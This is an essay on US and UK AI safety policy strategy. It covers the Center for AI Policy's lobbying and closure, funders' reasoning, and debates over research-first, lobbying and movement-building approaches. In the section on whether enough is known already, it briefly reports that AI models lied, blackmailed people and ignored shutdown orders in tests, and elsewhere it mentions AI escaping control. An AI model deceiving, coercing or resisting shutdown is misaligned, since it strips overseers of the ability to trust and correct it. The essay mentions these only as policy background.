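CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It had ten staff by January 2025, including former congressional aides, and two lobbyists to cover all of Congress. By May 2025, Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 appearances in the mainstream press.

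He also said that CAIP met most of the staff responsible for AI in both chambers about once a quarter. This is hard to take literally, because the total averages about 53 meetings a quarter, enough to visit one in ten of the 535 members' offices. Either he meant a fairly small group of key staff, or most of the meetings came late, when CAIP had more people.

Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. The changes included widening a safety office's powers and protecting its officials' financial independence. None of those bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He wouldn't name the offices because that would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check whether the same changes would have happened anyway.

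CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. CAIP also backed two candidates for Congress. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later sent AI companies a non-binding letter about their safety promises, with wording similar to CAIP's questionnaire for candidates. The similar wording is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings because it is less likely to appear by chance.

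CAIP ran out of money before its work could lead to a law. In 2024, some donors promised six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025, funding fell by more than half, and Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund.

The funders gave few reasons. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes". It judged CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still below the high bar it set for 501(c)(4) groups. It added that several other organisations were now doing good advocacy. Longview said only that it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could wipe out humanity. Green-Lowe complained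 that none of the funders used a written scoring system, so he couldn't tell what level of success would have been enough.

A former employee puts more of the blame on CAIP. He says it hired too fast and put people in the wrong roles, and that disagreements over direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. He had expected to find that funders opposed advocacy in general, but people who knew the funding world persuaded him that CAIP's own failings mattered more than he had thought. He says nobody really knows whether CAIP's work had any effect.

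Outside readers offered other explanations. One, who worked in government relations, thought hostile press coverage of the links between AI safety groups and their wealthy backers might have frightened donors away. Another warned small donors about adverse selection, because when every large funder has declined, those funders may know something discouraging that they don't want to say in public.

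The closure is therefore weak evidence about lobbying itself. Open Philanthropy did fund Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was willing to pay for lobbying by people it trusted more. The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve to review important federal bills in confidence and to support a network of volunteers. It said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart.

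### Objections and replies

Some critics think the policies are too weak, and that if advanced AI could kill everyone, advocates should lobby for a ban instead of audits. Green-Lowe agreed that an enforceable worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better. But when CAIP staff raised a ban or a pause, congressional aides stared blankly and the meeting soon ended, whereas talking about audits got them invited back. He also argued that a government that wanted a pause would first need to know who owns the chips and have people who could analyse the data, both of which CAIP's bill would provide. He guessed that protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War might make a pause politically possible.

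Others asked why CAIP didn't concentrate on easier bills, such as those giving NIST more money. CAIP endorsed several, but he expected them to pass whenever Congress took up AI, and other groups were already working on them. If he was right about their chances, more work from CAIP would have made little difference to those bills. But the bills CAIP cared about most were much less likely to pass.

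A more basic objection is that safety advocates can't outspend an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars, and would do better to solve the technical problem of making AI safe. Companies want safe products, the argument goes, and would adopt a cheap solution without being told to. He largely accepted this about technical research, which he had never wanted to cut. He was criticizing governance research, where even a finished solution has no effect until someone in power adopts it.

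Green-Lowe responded to the fear that regulation would drive AI abroad by arguing that companies already pay very high rents to stay near San Francisco, and that their scarce experts would be unlikely to move their families to China. One reader thought it more likely that developers might stay while investment moved elsewhere, or that American cloud companies might respond to strict rules on training their own models by offering Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that a firm would have to stop selling to Americans to escape American law. Green-Lowe conceded that some loss of influence was possible, but he thought it worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe.

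Another objection is that AI changes too quickly for a law drafted now to stay useful. CAIP's bill relied partly on compute thresholds, which could soon cover the wrong models. The bill included an office to update them, but his main answer was that waiting won't help, since AI will be changing even faster in a few years. A law that prevents a disaster in 2028 has served its purpose even if it is obsolete by 2032. This argument assumes that the obsolete law does no harm. If it stops Congress from passing a better one, that harm has to be weighed against the early benefit.

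Lobbying may not be the best kind of advocacy. A commenter on a newer post, *Stop donating to AI safety research*, pointed out that lobbying is only one part of advocacy, and was unsure how it compared with the other kinds that ordinary charities can do. The author replied that the legal distinction was still useful to donors because it affects who else can fund a group. If lobbying works, that is a reason for individuals to give to lobbying groups that foundations avoid.

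## The case for working out the strategy first

Green-Lowe's case for lobbying depends on the bills lowering risk. People who want to work out the strategy first doubt that anyone knows whether most AI policies would do so. If a bill is as likely to raise risk as to lower it, a lobbyist who doubles its chance of passing does not reduce risk on average.

Subsidies for American chip factories, for example, could give American companies a longer lead over China, which the companies could use to test their systems more carefully. But more chips could bring powerful AI sooner and leave everyone less time to prepare. However carefully the subsidies are drafted, whether they are a good idea depends on which effect is larger.

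Mistakes can also last. In 1992 Congress required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to build in copy controls, and the law was soon mostly obsolete because people copied music on personal computers instead. That mistake did little damage, but a bad AI law could do more, because companies and agencies organise themselves around rules and then resist changing them. Green-Lowe wanted to concentrate on Congress partly because it rarely repeals its laws, which is an advantage only if those laws are right.

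### From a research agenda to a list of policies

Allan Dafoe, who led GovAI when it was part of Oxford University, set out many of the open questions in a research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018). He imagined a leading AI lab concluding, a year later, that it could reach superhuman ability in areas such as hacking, persuasion or strategy within 6 to 24 months. Nobody would know which abilities were coming first, how to build the system safely or what arrangements between countries would prevent a dangerous race. He thought researchers should prepare advice for that moment.

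He divided the work into three clusters. The first covered the technology, such as how fast it would advance and what inputs it required. The second covered politics, including how companies and governments would compete for the technology. The third covered which institutions people would choose if they could design them freely. He didn't recommend what to work on first, because he thought researchers should specialise in what they were good at. The agenda consisted mostly of questions and gave legislators almost no instructions.

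Three years later most of the questions were still open. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, wrote in 2021 that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field. They agreed on very little. They disagreed about which goals would do more good than harm, and even about whether faster AI progress made a catastrophe more or less likely, a question that affects almost every policy. He advised people to build skills and credibility for a future "crunch time" when the biggest decisions would be made. He guessed that crunch time, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

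This view probably helps explain why funders paid for so much research and so little lobbying. But Muehlhauser warned people who wanted more research that he and several others had been trying for years to work out which goals were worth pursuing, and he wasn't sure they had learned much. One reader replied that hardly anyone had really tried, since he had seen very few basic exercises such as listing possible goals or planning for different scenarios.

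Open Philanthropy paid for one such exercise. Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding each of 53 goals, and what overall plan they had for getting through the arrival of transformative AI. Strategic research like this can go out of date as quickly as a law can. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and a co-author later admitted that the report might seem to have odd omissions.

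By April 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to name some policies. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) suggested licences for developing the most advanced models and for assembling large clusters of chips. It also suggested independent safety tests, better security against theft, incident reporting, clearer liability, and off switches for data centres. Muehlhauser warned that any of the 12 could do more harm than good, and that as far as he knew none was detailed enough to enact.

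All four parts of CAIP's bill (audits, liability, hardware and emergency powers) have a counterpart on this list. The lobbyist and the cautious funder therefore agreed on much of the content but disagreed about how sure anyone should be before pushing for it.

Muehlhauser had good reason to be cautious, because he had changed his mind about chip subsidies within the past year. He had weakly supported them but now weakly opposed them, mainly because they might bring powerful AI sooner. He said more analysis could change his mind again. In between, Congress had passed the CHIPS Act, which provided more than $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research.

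Critics of regulation can also ask for more analysis. In *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that security features on chips would amount to a surveillance society for computers, and that nobody had even modelled the fears behind the listed ideas.

### What the research contains

The Institute for Law & AI's review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the field's work into clarifying problems, identifying options and making proposals. For example, researchers studying whether to restrict access to AI chips might clarify the problem by estimating how much computing power a dangerous system would need and who could get it. They might also look at how well governments controlled earlier technologies, or run a wargame.

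To identify options, someone would first ask who could do something about the risk, such as chipmakers, cloud companies or export officials. They would then work out what powers each has and how an outsider might persuade them to use those powers. They would propose a licensing scheme or a treaty only after that.

By its own estimate, the review covers at most about 70 percent of the work on many of these questions, because much of that work is unpublished. Legislators can't use unpublished analysis that they never see, though it may still help a funder.

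Some recent proposals come much closer to legislation. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes banning the government from using AI for certain sensitive purposes unless Congress passes a law approving the particular system. It loosely models this procedure on the Senate's power to approve senior officials, so members of Congress would already roughly understand it.

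### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that the government should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly acquiring the information, staff and legal powers it would need to regulate well later. They start from four assumptions:

- Transformative AI could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to handle it.
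- A technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- The government will need years to become capable of providing that oversight.

The last assumption is their reason for not waiting. They still mostly want legislation, and they are fairly specific about it.

They would start by having developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures confidentially to a federal agency and publish whatever was less sensitive. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which they estimate would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea. Once reporting was working, the government would require audits to check whether a company's safety plan was good enough and whether the company was following it.

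They also want Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. California's SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer who notices a danger while doing other work isn't covered. Existing laws against retaliation mostly cover people who report illegal acts, and releasing a dangerous model may not be illegal.

Winter and Bullock would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider role. Britain gives its equivalent roughly ten times CAISI's current funding. They would also pay government experts more, keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies, and write security standards that AI companies must meet to receive federal contracts and grants.

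They want an agency to decide which models a law covers, because legislatures update definitions too slowly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the full cost was closer to the bill's threshold than it looks, but California would have needed a new bill to lower the threshold.

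They advise waiting until Congress has decided on a federal rule before preempting state laws, and then overriding only those that cover the same ground. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if it blocked state AI laws first and promised a federal one later, there might be no state or federal AI law for years.

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on all this, because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost. Like Green-Lowe's trillion-dollar estimate, this reasoning would justify almost any programme that did no harm. Time is also limited. If Congress passes so few laws, work on one AI bill may leave less time for another.

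They deliberately left out emergency powers. Researchers have long favoured these because an AI that escapes control, or a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, would require very fast action. But a government could use the same powers against its opponents. Winter and Bullock point to the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they thought the government appeared to be using powers meant for wars and foreign enemies to punish an American company over a contract. CAIP's bill included emergency powers, so in this case more thought about strategy changes what a bill should contain, not just how confident people should be about it.

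One objection is that a government with more capacity to regulate will use it too soon. Proponents reply that reporting rules and safety tests are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. This reply is convincing for a whistleblower law but less convincing for their plan to let an agency redefine which models are covered, because the agency could then impose duties on more companies without a vote.

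Somebody still has to draft these laws and lobby for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a lobbying group, already does some of this. Its *Our Priorities* lists a stronger CAISI established in statute, whistleblower protection, and opposition to preemption until strong federal rules exist.

### Preparing for an intelligence explosion

Forethought, a research nonprofit, studies what would happen if AI took over most research, including research on AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, compared with roughly 4 percent for human research effort. If those trends last until AI matches the human effort, total research effort will then grow extremely fast.

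Legislatures wouldn't speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

The paper accepts that some problems can be left to the smarter AI that comes later. For example, someone who spends years searching for new drugs by hand may find that AI soon makes the effort pointless. Other problems need work earlier. A small group could use AI to seize power before anyone has an AI that could help prevent it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and because politicians serve fixed terms, those in office when the intelligence explosion starts will probably still be there for much of it.

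Some agreements also become harder to reach once it is clear who is winning. Today the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the benefits to a 20 percent chance of getting everything, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

Their advice to governments starts with fairly ordinary changes. Civil servants who work on sensitive matters often can't use the best AI models, so governments should fix their procurement and privacy rules and start training staff. They should also pay more for expertise in AI and security. Governments could agree in advance on a trigger that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may look too small to justify a response.

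Other parts of the programme are much further from a vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse want early work on who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. They say research is the most important task for now on digital minds.

Forethought's newer work deals with more immediate decisions. In one paper listed under *Our research*, Stefan Torges proposes laws on how armies, police and intelligence agencies may use AI, with oversight from other branches of government, because if AI replaces soldiers and officials, nobody may be left to refuse an unlawful order. In another, Avi Parrack argues that the United States could probably safely slow its most advanced AI research because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. The main danger would be slowing down while export controls were also failing.

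These researchers still disagree about whether some policies help at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest speeding up some AI progress now, so that the change is spread over a longer period and is less sudden at its peak. Muehlhauser, by contrast, had turned against chip subsidies because they might speed up AI.

The effect of export controls is just as uncertain. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, written for the AI Futures Project, Marsh tests policies by tracing their effects through detailed scenarios. Controls on chips weaken China's position in a race, which could make China more willing to agree to a slowdown. But they also make racing more attractive to the United States, which could then refuse a slowdown. Marsh isn't sure which effect matters more, and opinions within the project vary.

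He is confident about only a few steps. He thinks Congress should set up a two-year joint committee on advanced AI that can subpoena the heads of AI companies. The executive branch should build a registry of advanced chips and prepare a way to convert data centres so that they can run approved models but can't train new ones. Both would make it easier to check compliance with an international agreement, without committing the government to sign one.

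### What a delay is worth

A simple calculation shows when it is better to wait for research. Suppose a policy has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by one point. These numbers are invented. Passing the policy now is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points

Now suppose the legislature waits for research that settles the question, and passes the policy only if it helps. If it can certainly still pass the policy then, waiting is worth

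0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points

Waiting is three times as good as acting now because it avoids the harmful cases, but the policy window may close in the meantime. If the policy can still pass with probability *q*, waiting is worth 0.6*q*. That is more than the 0.2 from acting now only when *q* is above one third.

The answer changes quickly as people become more confident in the policy:

| Chance that the policy helps | Value of passing it now (points) | Value of waiting if it can still pass (points) | Waiting is better if the chance of still passing it is |
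|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.6 | above 33% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.75 | above 67% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.9 | above 89% |

Research seldom settles a question. If the research gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, waiting on the original policy is worth 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4 points, again multiplied by *q*, so the chance of still passing it has to be above 50 percent. If the research is right only 60 percent of the time, there is no point in waiting. Muehlhauser's years of work produced little, which suggests that 80 percent may be optimistic for the biggest questions.

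Whether a mistake can be undone also matters. If the legislature had a 50 percent chance of repealing a harmful law before it did any damage, passing the original policy now would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 points instead of 0.2. If the legislature could always repeal a harmful law in time, it should pass the policy now and repeal it if it turned out to be harmful.

The same arithmetic explains the appeal of Winter and Bullock's plan. Suppose research would be right 70 percent of the time and there is a 50 percent chance of still passing the policy afterwards. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points, so acting now is better. If reporting rules improve the research until it is right 90 percent of the time, and a well-staffed agency raises the chance of acting in time to 70 percent, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 points, which is better than acting now.

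### Whether enough is known already

Green-Lowe replied in 2025 that enough was known to pass some basic rules. He thought radical uncertainty was reasonable only at the beginning of a field. Gregor Mendel, who discovered how plants inherit their traits, could hardly have recommended laws to protect biodiversity, but nobody today needs more research to know that wetlands help. Green-Lowe thought AI governance was past that stage because researchers understood why training can produce goals that a developer didn't intend, and models had lied, blackmailed people and ignored orders to shut down in tests.

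He had simple rules in mind. Before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars, a company would have to check with someone else, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator. A second opinion seems unlikely to increase the risk of a catastrophe. He said anyone who still doubted that safety rules were good should name a specific downside.

Some people feared that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few big companies. He answered that a company able to spend a billion dollars on computing could spend a million on an audit. Others feared that regulation would lead to nationalisation. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, even though the country was at war in Korea and needed the steel for ammunition.

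His argument works well for audits, but it doesn't support his broader claim that any of a wide range of rules would be better than none, because evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't show that a particular law makes it safer. He also accepted that an early measure can backfire, and he doubted that Biden's order on AI had been worth rushing, because it would have reduced risk only slightly and may have made stronger policies harder to pass.

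Each side is right about different policies. Green-Lowe, Muehlhauser, and Winter and Bullock all support some form of independent audit, and Muehlhauser, like Winter and Bullock, also wants companies to report incidents. The chance that rules like these help may be close to 90 percent, and waiting is rarely worthwhile in that row of the table. People who have thought for years about export controls, chip subsidies and emergency powers disagree about whether they do more good than harm. The chance that these policies help may be below 60 percent, and the case for doing the research first is much stronger for them.

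Green-Lowe also argued that waiting risks losing the chance to act, and this risk depends heavily on how soon transformative AI arrives. Suppose the research takes two years and there is a 20 percent chance each year that the policy window closes. The chance that it stays open is 0.8², or 64 percent. With perfect research, waiting is better than acting now for a policy that has a 60 percent chance of helping, but not for one with a 75 percent chance. If the yearly chance of the window closing is 50 percent, there is only a 25 percent chance that it is still open after two years, and acting now is better in both cases.

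Short timelines make hasty laws riskier too, because there is less time to notice a mistake and repeal it. Winter and Bullock's plan also becomes harder to carry out in time, since they think building a capable agency takes years. Long timelines make research more worthwhile, but they also leave more time to correct a bad law, so they don't clearly favour waiting.

Forecasts of the time left before transformative AI have been getting shorter. At an expert discussion described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants took this as a reason to plan early despite the uncertainty. Muehlhauser guessed a range of dates for the start of crunch time, and the earliest has already passed. A researcher who expects transformative AI in three years should probably choose questions that take months to answer and could affect a bill Congress might soon consider.

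## The case for building political power first

A finished bill or a good analysis is useless if no politician has a reason to act on it. Some people in AI safety think this lack of political incentive is the main problem. In terms of the earlier formula, they think a serious bill is so unlikely to pass that improving its text or learning more about its effects hardly changes the result.

Political power is attractive because it helps every bill at once. As a made-up example, suppose ten good bills each have a 2 percent chance of passing. Drafting that doubles one bill's chance adds 0.02 laws on average. A campaign that makes politicians care about the whole subject, and raises all ten bills to 6 percent, adds 0.4. Political power can also help bad bills, so it matters what the campaign makes politicians care about.

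### Why expert advice stopped working

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, set out this view in February 2025 in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*. He thought expert advice had worked in 2023 because politicians knew they didn't understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. The experts who did also warned them about the risks. Leicht credits repeated meetings of this kind with persuading Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to found the AI Safety Institute and host the first AI safety summit.

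By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI and had less use for neutral briefings. They also knew more about who was on which side. An aide could find an expert's position on California's SB 1047 with one search, and many Republicans saw safety rules as a Biden policy. One reader of the essay compared this to the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favoured a ban relied on their expertise, and the public stopped seeing them as objective when equally qualified scientists disagreed.

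Experts whose advice is just one opinion among many need another means of getting politicians to prioritize it. Leicht considered three and thought the safety movement had none of them.

Voters told pollsters they supported AI safety rules, but they did not name AI safety among the issues that mattered most to them. Opponents of regulation could appeal to issues voters did care about, such as economic growth and competition with China.

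A political party could also adopt the cause. AI safety bills would then pass when that party next won power, and the other party would rarely manage to repeal them all. But Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats closely enough that the Trump administration turned against it, and Democrats barely protested because they didn't care enough about the issue.

The last option was to pass laws through what Leicht and others call "Secret Congress", where both parties agree on bills that get little publicity. This works only for proposals with minor downsides. If a bill might slow economic growth or help China catch up, one party can gain by attacking it in public.

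A disaster might change all this, as Green-Lowe hoped when he planned to have a bill ready for a crisis. Leicht didn't want to depend on one, because AI might go well until the first serious accident, which might be too large to recover from.

### Two warnings and a remedy

Some advocates hoped to win over Republicans by talking about "AI security" instead of "AI safety". Leicht thought congressional offices would soon notice that the same people were asking for the same rules. He thought a new name could help only if it marked a real change, and he asked advocates which of their 2023 proposals they were willing to give up.

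He also warned against small victories that do a lot of political damage, such as state AI laws or alliances with environmentalists against data centres. If a state law drove a few start-ups away, opponents would blame the safety movement for it in every later debate. He doubted that a law in Texas would have much effect on how superhuman AI arrives, so he didn't think the risk was worth taking.

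A week later, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, he proposed a more varied movement. The same few funders and training programmes had produced groups with similar opinions and methods, so one group's mistake damaged them all. He wanted some groups to be openly Republican, others to work with unions, and others to specialise in a single danger such as cyberattacks. He also wanted to keep research, lobbying and protest separate, so that a protester's outrageous claims wouldn't stop a minister from meeting a researcher.

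Suppose four groups each have an independent 30 percent chance of a ruinous scandal or political mistake. If outsiders see them as one movement, so that any one failure ruins them all, the chance of losing all four is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴). If outsiders see them as separate, the chance is below 1 percent (0.3⁴).

This works only if outsiders believe the groups are separate, which is difficult when they share funders. Leicht hoped that partisan and specialised groups would find new donors. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile article in the partisan outlet The Dossier, has since made the accusation he feared. It called Humans First, a group that courts conservatives, a front for effective altruism, the charity movement from which much of AI safety grew. The article is poor evidence about Humans First, but any new group with the same funders can expect the same attack.

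### What Leicht has revised

Leicht first became more sceptical of mass campaigning. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, from September 2025, he argued that a movement needs a simple, lasting demand, while the best AI policy keeps changing. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already have been out of date. Road safety campaigners can track deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but no similar figure exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe. He expected anger about jobs and technology companies to dominate the movement.

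Leicht also thought that paid organising would discredit genuine support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thought they did so because figures such as Steve Bannon had convinced them that ordinary conservatives opposed the ban. If safety funders had been organising those conservatives, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as fake. He preferred narrow groups like Encode, which had combined its reputation as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

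By summer 2026 his main worry had changed from too little leverage to too much money going to too few groups. In *The Flood* he predicted that staff at AI companies would soon get rich from selling shares and would want to spend on safety. Only a handful of groups could take the money, and most of them relied on the same political strategy. He wanted "an AI safety PAC in every backyard", with groups that could each speak to a different kind of politician.

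He no longer thought AI safety might stay a marginal cause, and he was more tolerant of campaigns he disliked. He had told funders in 2025 to avoid movement-building, but now he told donors who believed in a pause to fund groups that wanted one. He had called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in March.

Leicht's warning about state laws looks weaker than it did. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would put the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law and strengthen CAISI. In return, it would preempt many state laws on AI development. The state laws Leicht had thought hardly worth the effort gave Congress a model to copy and safety advocates something to trade. He liked the draft but didn't revisit his warning.

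Part of his 2025 diagnosis is also out of date. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that 56 percent of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some Democrats now want their party to adopt the issue. Gioino (2026) reported in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* that Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, was trying to get the party to agree on a position. Passing a law quietly has probably become harder because many more people are paying attention to AI.

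### Telling people plainly about extinction

ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies in Britain, the United States and Canada, wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. It thinks the main reason politicians don't act is that nobody has told them about the danger. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes designing policies to prevent superintelligence, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process and asking them to take a position.

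In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say they want the public to know as well, because a ban would require a country to give up economic and military advantages and pressure others to do the same. They argue that officials would accept this only if they heard the same demand from legislators, journalists, voters and their own families.

Those who favor building political power first also think the public has to fear extinction in particular, because a government can satisfy voters who just dislike AI with half measures. ControlAI therefore no longer campaigns on other harms, though it used to run short campaigns on subjects such as deepfakes, partly to get funding (Alfour, 2026, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*).

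Alfour describes four stages: getting a lawmaker's attention, informing them, persuading them to care and giving them something to do. He says ControlAI can skip the persuasion because lawmakers already want to stay alive. After more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, he and his colleagues say one honest conversation is often enough. They use counts of public supporters and speeches as performance measures, so that a new employee knows what to improve.

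A commenter objected that persuasion may not be needed to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement but may be essential to pass a law that costs companies a lot of money. Alfour replied that he wants to lead lawmakers through a series of public actions, each harder than the last. The plan is sensible, but success with the early actions doesn't show that the later ones will work.

Miotti and colleagues put their chance of winning a ban at about 10 percent with $50 million a year and 30 percent with $500 million. On those guesses, each of the first 10 percentage points costs $5 million a year, and each of the next 20 costs $22.5 million. They think these odds are possible for this much money because hardly anyone wants to die, so a ban has few natural opponents. That is true only among people who believe the danger is real. An investor who thinks the danger is tiny could still lose money from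 a ban, and a general who doubts it still worries about China, so both would need persuading.

Closely related pause campaigns seek to stop the development of more powerful AI, at least for a time, and rely more on protests and volunteers. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that a pause should become a serious option even if governments ultimately choose something else. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* questions how much support these campaigns can attract, because demands such as asking every chief executive to pause if the others do will draw only a limited number of people to protests.

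### Treating AI safety as a fight against corporate power

Populists would start from what people already resent. A former campaign manager for Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, makes their case in *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026). The writer, who now advises Guardrails Alliance, argues that the fight over AI is the same kind that unions and the populist left have always had with large companies. On this view, the companies will resist any rule that greatly reduces the risk of extinction, such as a pause, because it will also reduce their profits.

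The adviser wants to fight other harms at the same time, including AI that denies people health benefits, takes their jobs or talks to their children at school. Laws against these harms would also reduce profits, and the adviser thinks the harms leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe. One law won't end the conflict, because the technology will keep advancing for decades.

Tech workers and unions launched the super PAC Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with $5 million, against more than $100 million from Silicon Valley donors, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). Gage describes its aim as making AI industry money so toxic that candidates refuse it. That could work on a small budget, because the group wouldn't have to match the industry's advertising if it could make each donation embarrassing for the candidate who took it. All five candidates it opposed in the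 November general election lost, though most were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats.

### Allies and parties

ControlAI and the populists both want to reach ordinary people, but they need those people to believe different things. ControlAI thinks vague hostility to AI can do harm, while the populists want to organise that hostility.

The left disagrees about whether AI could cause human extinction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the country had a strict safety system. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) defended them against left-wing critics who think talk of extinction is advertising for the companies. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) rejected the prediction of extinction but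 thought it might still help the movement against big technology companies. Members of such a coalition can oppose the companies for different reasons.

ControlAI expects extinction risk to stay a nonpartisan issue. According to Gage, the populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to AI money. They sometimes oppose Democrats, and one of the five losing candidates was a Democratic congressman, Jimmy Gomez. But a supporter of pausing, commenting at Transformer, warned that a purely left-wing movement won't influence a right-wing administration. Even if Democrats make large gains in Congress, President Trump can veto a bill.

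### Whether AI companies can be partners

Anthropic is the hardest case. By November 2026 it had given $40 million to Public First Action, Gage reports, twice the amount known earlier. The group and its allied PACs support candidates from both parties. Without Anthropic, the safety movement would have far less to spend on elections. Safety researchers inside the big AI companies have also won computing power for research on controlling AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

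The Guardrails adviser thinks Anthropic's reputation as the responsible company is probably just branding. Anthropic now has public shareholders to satisfy, and the adviser thinks the AI bill it circulated in 2026 is weak. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry or let it control the story. Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI say company leaders are not being honest, because they talk about jobs and other risks when they should be talking about extinction. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* makes a similar accusation about Anthropic's lobbyists, but offers little proof beyond telling readers to ask officials.

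The argument from profits is weaker than it sounds, because a company that won't slow down alone might still support a law that slows every company down. Suppose it would earn $10 billion a year without rules, $8 billion under the law and $3 billion if it slowed down alone. Supporting the law could make sense for its owners if they thought the lower risk was worth $2 billion a year to them. Public shareholders may care less about the risk than the founders do, so the populists have some reason to expect Anthropic to become a worse ally. Its lobbying on a strong bill that might pass would be better evidence of how good an ally it is than its donations or its need for profit.

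Anthropic's money is also a political liability, because opponents can describe every group it funds as a front for the company. Leicht wrote in December 2025 that Anthropic could no longer be a neutral authority, a policy advocate and a political renegade all at once.

### What to ask for

The Trahan-Obernolte draft forced groups to choose whether to accept the loss of some state laws in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced AI. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk might accept if the federal rules were strong, but unions and child safety groups would lose laws they want and get little back. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had worked with such groups against the earlier ban on state laws, ran advertisements attacking Trahan over preemption.

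Leicht thought the bill was unlikely to pass anyway. He was more worried that other politicians would see the advertisements and decide not to propose compromises of their own. The group's strategy is defensible if it has time to wait, since growing public concern may produce a better offer. If transformative AI arrives before that, turning the deal down will have been a serious mistake. ControlAI's supporters might reject the draft because it would regulate the race to superintelligence without stopping it.

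### The reply from quieter policy work

People who prefer to work quietly with both parties can answer that political interest in AI safety comes and goes. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, notes that it faded quickly between the British safety summit of 2023 and the Paris summit of 2025, where Vice President Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone argues that advocates can still keep the subject under discussion when interest is low. A group that has spent those years attacking officials will find this harder.

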